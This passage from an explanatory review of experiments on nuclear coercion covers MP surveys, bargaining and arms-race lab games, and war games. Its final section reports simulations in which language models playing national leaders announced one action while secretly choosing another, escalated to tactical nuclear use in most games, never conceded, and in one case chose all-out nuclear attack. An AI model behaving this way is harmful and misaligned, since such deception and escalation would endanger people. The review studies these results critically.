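Both explicit threats were significantly more credible and more effective than the ambiguous one, but the differences were small. Automation had almost no effect on how likely the MPs thought a nuclear strike was, but it made them more willing to yield. Support for crossing the line was about 9 percentage points lower than after the other explicit threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, since nobody can reason with it, or may have thought a retreat would be easier to explain to voters.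 The survey did not test either explanation.

### How much the survey shows

The evidence on automation is stronger in one respect than the evidence on explicit threats, because each member of the public read one explicit version, chosen at random. Everyone had read the ambiguous threat first, so some people may have changed their answers because they noticed that the second version was meant to be more frightening, although Schwartz and Horowitz cite research that found little sign of this problem in similar surveys.

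The survey also had no group that read about an invasion without a threat, and none that read an explicit threat to use conventional weapons. It can therefore show that one kind of nuclear threat works better than another, but not how much Russia would gain by making a nuclear threat at all.

The MPs' estimates are also hard to take literally. On average they saw more than a one in three chance of a nuclear strike, yet they did not on balance oppose crossing the line. In Powell's formula for resolve, a 38 percent risk is acceptable only if the difference between winning and yielding is at least 38 percent as large as the difference between winning and suffering the strike. Some MPs may care that much about defending an ally, but more probably, many gave a high number to express alarm and would have been far more cautious if they had believed it. If so, the changes between versions are more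 informative than the figures.

Participants could also believe in the automation more easily than they would in a real crisis, because they read that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was on.

Explicit threats may be more credible because they carry higher audience costs. Schwartz and Horowitz cite experiments by Michal Smetana, Marek Vranka and Ondrej Rosendorf (2023), who found that Americans punish a leader for backing down from an explicit nuclear threat but not from a vague one. This may not apply to Putin, whose public has much less power over him. British participants may simply have thought that a leader who explicitly mentions nuclear weapons is more likely to use them.

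The threats also had drawbacks for Russia. Compared with the ambiguous threat, the explicit ones made the public see Russia as more dangerous. They also made people more willing to increase defence spending significantly and less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons. Automation did not significantly add to this backlash, perhaps because hostility was already so high after any explicit threat. In the first experiment, automation raised the public's estimate of the chance of an accidental launch by more than 13 points. MPs saw no significant difference in that risk. An impatient leader might accept these drawbacks, since a coercer would gain from a concession at once, while British rearmament would take years.

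### Games with real losses

In a laboratory game, experimenters can let players carry out a threat, because the disaster is only a loss of money. In the ordinary game of chicken, each player chooses only once, so nobody can raise the pressure. Chuah, Hoffmann and Larner (2011), in *Escalation Bargaining*, designed a version in which players can escalate first. Outcomes that could have been better for one player without being worse for the other were significantly more common than in an equivalent game of chicken. Their analysis of how rational players would behave had not predicted this.

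The same three researchers then tested whether people stick to their plans. In *Elicitation effects in a multi-stage bargaining experiment* (2013), some participants made each decision as the stakes rose, while others stated in advance what they would do at every stage. Those who decided stage by stage more often made choices that led bargaining to fail. People in this game were thus more reckless when acting than when planning, the reverse of the usual credibility problem. This result fits Pauly and McDermott's view of leaders under stress better than it fits Powell's rational players.

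The dollar auction comes closer to Powell's model of a crisis. An auctioneer sells a sum of money to the highest bidder, but the second-highest bidder must also pay their bid. If bids rise in small steps, both pay roughly what the loser was willing to bid. In Powell's model, both states likewise run roughly the risk that the loser was willing to run. *Competitive Escalation and Interventions*, by Hafenbrädl and Woike, reports a series of experiments with 1,229 people in which most participants, including experienced managers, bid more than the prize was worth.

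Bidding more than the prize is worth is not always irrational. Someone who has been outbid after offering €9 will lose that €9 if he stops, so it can make sense to risk another €1 or €2 for a good chance of winning €10. In the standard solution for this kind of contest between two identical bidders, each should be prepared to bid past the value of the prize about 37 percent of the time. A majority of participants did so, which is a higher share, but the comparison is rough because online participants bid against a computer.

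Setting a limit beforehand did not stop people from overbidding. Having already played the same or a similar game helped, as did learning what it had cost others. Hafenbrädl and Woike attribute this to people's difficulty, when calm, in foreseeing how the excitement of a contest will affect them. This fits Betts's view that the superpowers learned from their confrontations over Berlin and Cuba.

People also depart from theory in sealed auctions where everyone pays their own bid. Those for whom bidding is cheap tend to bid more than the equilibrium predicts, while those for whom it is costly bid little or nothing. If governments behaved this way, the more resolute would run greater risks than in Powell's table, and the less resolute would give way sooner. But people who overpay by a few euros in a laboratory may still be very cautious when they could lose everything.

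Other laboratory games use a shared risk instead of a rising price. Suppose two players each claim part of a sum that may be 20 or 12, and both get nothing if their claims add up to more than the true amount. If one claims 10, the other can safely claim only 2. Claiming 10 as well pays more on average if the chance that the sum is 20 is above one in five. So a bold claim by one player makes a bold claim more attractive to the other. In experiments with this kind of game, groups often settled on dangerous claims even when every member disliked risk, and did so more often when the larger sum was more likely.

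Raising the cost of conflict can also encourage people to settle. Miettinen and colleagues (2019) had pairs negotiate, and if they failed to agree, the worse-placed player could escalate. Escalation cost both players money and left the winner to chance. Disagreement was less common when escalation cost more, as Schelling's argument implies. But players were also more likely to escalate when the outcome was riskier, which suggests that people who are already losing may be drawn to risk.

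Governments decide in groups, but most of these games use individual players. In *Team Equilibrium in Crisis Bargaining Games*, Kim, Palfrey and Zeidel (2025) varied the size and voting rules of teams playing a game of bluff, in which a team risks a loss but gains if its opponent concedes. The teams' behaviour also departed from the standard equilibrium.

### A small model of mutual destruction

In *Arms Races and Conflict*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019) built a laboratory version of a nuclear arms race. Two players earned money over twelve rounds, and in each round either could buy a "rocket" for AU$1. A player could also pay AU$1.50 to strike. If the striker had more rockets, the other player lost all earlier earnings and 90 percent of later ones. If they had the same number, both suffered this loss, and if the striker had fewer, only the striker did.

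Players armed and attacked, although nobody could make money by striking and players who cared only about money should have done neither. In an earlier version of the experiment without an arms race, up to 80 percent of participants struck, apparently because they feared that the other player would.

Abbink and colleagues found that a balance of power was vital to peace in their game. When one player began with half a rocket more, so that the two could never be equal, strikes became far more common. This is good evidence for the value of a secure second strike, at least among students playing for money, but we can infer little from it about ordinary nuclear superiority. The stronger player could disarm the weaker one completely and suffer nothing in return, which a state with more warheads usually cannot do.

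Players also struck much less often when they could not see how many rockets their opponent had, although they bought about as many rockets as when they could. An unseen arsenal can deter because an attacker cannot be sure of having more rockets.

These players were trying to avoid an attack, and neither could demand anything from the other. The game therefore tests whether the prospect of mutual destruction keeps the peace, but not whether threatening it can win a concession.

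### War games

In war games, people play the role of governments and talk, plan and respond to events. Schwartz and Horowitz summarise a series of games that Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer ran with military officers, officials and academics from around the world and published in 2023. In a simulated crisis, some groups knew of a weakness in the computer systems that controlled their opponent's nuclear weapons. Many of them exploited it, and in one scenario between 11 and 21 percent of the groups with this advantage launched a nuclear attack.

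The result matters for coercion because a state has less to fear from an opponent whose weapons it may be able to switch off. It may then find its own nuclear threats easier to carry out and its opponent's easier to dismiss. But an opponent that doesn't know about the weakness has no more reason to back down than before.

Other games examine who makes the decisions and what weapons they have. In *Modeling Choices in Nuclear Warfighting*, Schofield (2012) grouped students by how much empathy they showed and put them in difficult positions in simulated nuclear confrontations. He wanted to see whether the more empathetic students could bargain without open communication, as Schelling thought adversaries could, and whether the others were as prone to escalate as one might expect. In *Evidence of the unthinkable*, Reddie and Goldblum (2023) used experimental war games to study whether nuclear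 weapons tailored to particular uses are destabilising, because scholars had been debating the question without data. The question bears directly on limited retaliation, which depends on small nuclear strikes not leading to larger ones.

Governments also run simulated crises. According to *New York Times* reporting cited by Schwartz and Horowitz, the Biden administration held one in which Moscow demanded that the West stop all military aid to Ukraine. Such an exercise can help officials discover choices they had not considered, but a single run cannot show how often a threat would succeed.

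War games need many players because each group that decides together counts as one result. A hundred players in groups of five produce only 20 results. If three of those groups launched a nuclear attack, the rate would be 15 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 3 to 38 percent. Experienced players know more about crises than students do, but they also know that their decisions in the game won't kill anyone, so they may act differently than they would in a real crisis.

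### Language models as national leaders

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, are much cheaper to use as players than people are. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

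Each turn, both sides assessed the crisis, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intended action and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory, and it gained more when the gap between the two actions was larger. A lead of five points won the game at once. If neither side reached that lead, the side ahead at the end won.

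Every game included nuclear threats or alerts, and at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of them. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of 268 nuclear-level actions, and after 18 percent of those that reached the tactical threshold. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, so de-escalation only meant doing something less violent.

The simulation also included Schelling's element of chance. A nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 percent chance of turning into something more extreme than the model had chosen, and the opponent could not tell that this was an accident. Two of the three all-out nuclear attacks in the tournament were accidents of this kind, and Gemini chose the third deliberately.

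Gemini also used the madman strategy most, describing its unpredictability as an asset in 29 percent of its turns. It won four of its twelve games, fewer than either of the other models. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2's opponents came to rely on its restraint and took advantage of it, and it lost all four such games against other models. With a deadline, it escalated far more and won six of eight. However, the deadline games used different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

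Payne concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred, but the scoring makes this hard to interpret. A model that held back while its opponent escalated lost territory, so the rules rewarded matching a threat. Every game also had a winner, even those with an all-out nuclear attack, so the simulation left out the national ruin that makes a real nuclear threat both frightening and hard to believe.

The 25 percent figure has no comparison group either. Nuclear moves would look quite effective if opponents de-escalated after 10 percent of conventional moves, but counterproductive if they did so after 40 percent. The 268 actions are also not independent, since they all come from three models in 21 games. Payne says this is too few games for firm statistical conclusions about all the findings.

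Even a much larger tournament would be weak evidence about human leaders. The models have no cities, families or careers to lose, and they do not feel the fear that helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev. They also learned from human writing, including Cold War strategy, so a model that reasons like Schelling may only be repeating him. One of the two leaders they played was described as unpredictable and willing to take risks, which may have encouraged talk of madness. In a separate comparison that Payne cites, Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) found language models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis.

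The results may not describe current AI systems well either, because developers have released newer models since the tournament, as Payne expected. He published the code, so other researchers can repeat the games with these models. They could also change the scoring to see how much of the escalation came from the rules.

### Belief, yielding and consequences

The studies measure different parts of coercion, and only some of them let a threat be carried out.

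| Study | Belief in the threat | Yielding | Can the threat be carried out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz and Horowitz | Estimated chance of nuclear use | Stated support for crossing Putin's line | No |
| Hafenbrädl and Woike | Not measured | When a bidder stops | Yes, both bidders lose money |
| Abbink and colleagues | Not measured | Not measured, since nobody makes a demand | Yes, players lose their earnings |
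| Schneider and colleagues | Not measured | Not the main question | Only in the game |
| Payne | Prediction of the opponent's next move | The opponent's next action | Only in the game |

Whether people believe a threat does not reliably show whether they will give way to it. Automation made British MPs more willing to give way without making them think a nuclear strike much more likely, while in Payne's games a model sometimes identified the danger and escalated anyway. A laboratory game could measure both belief and yielding by asking players to estimate the risk before each choice, then using a lottery to decide whether they lose their money. It could test Schelling's claim that people give way to a risk when they would not believe a threat of certain punishment.
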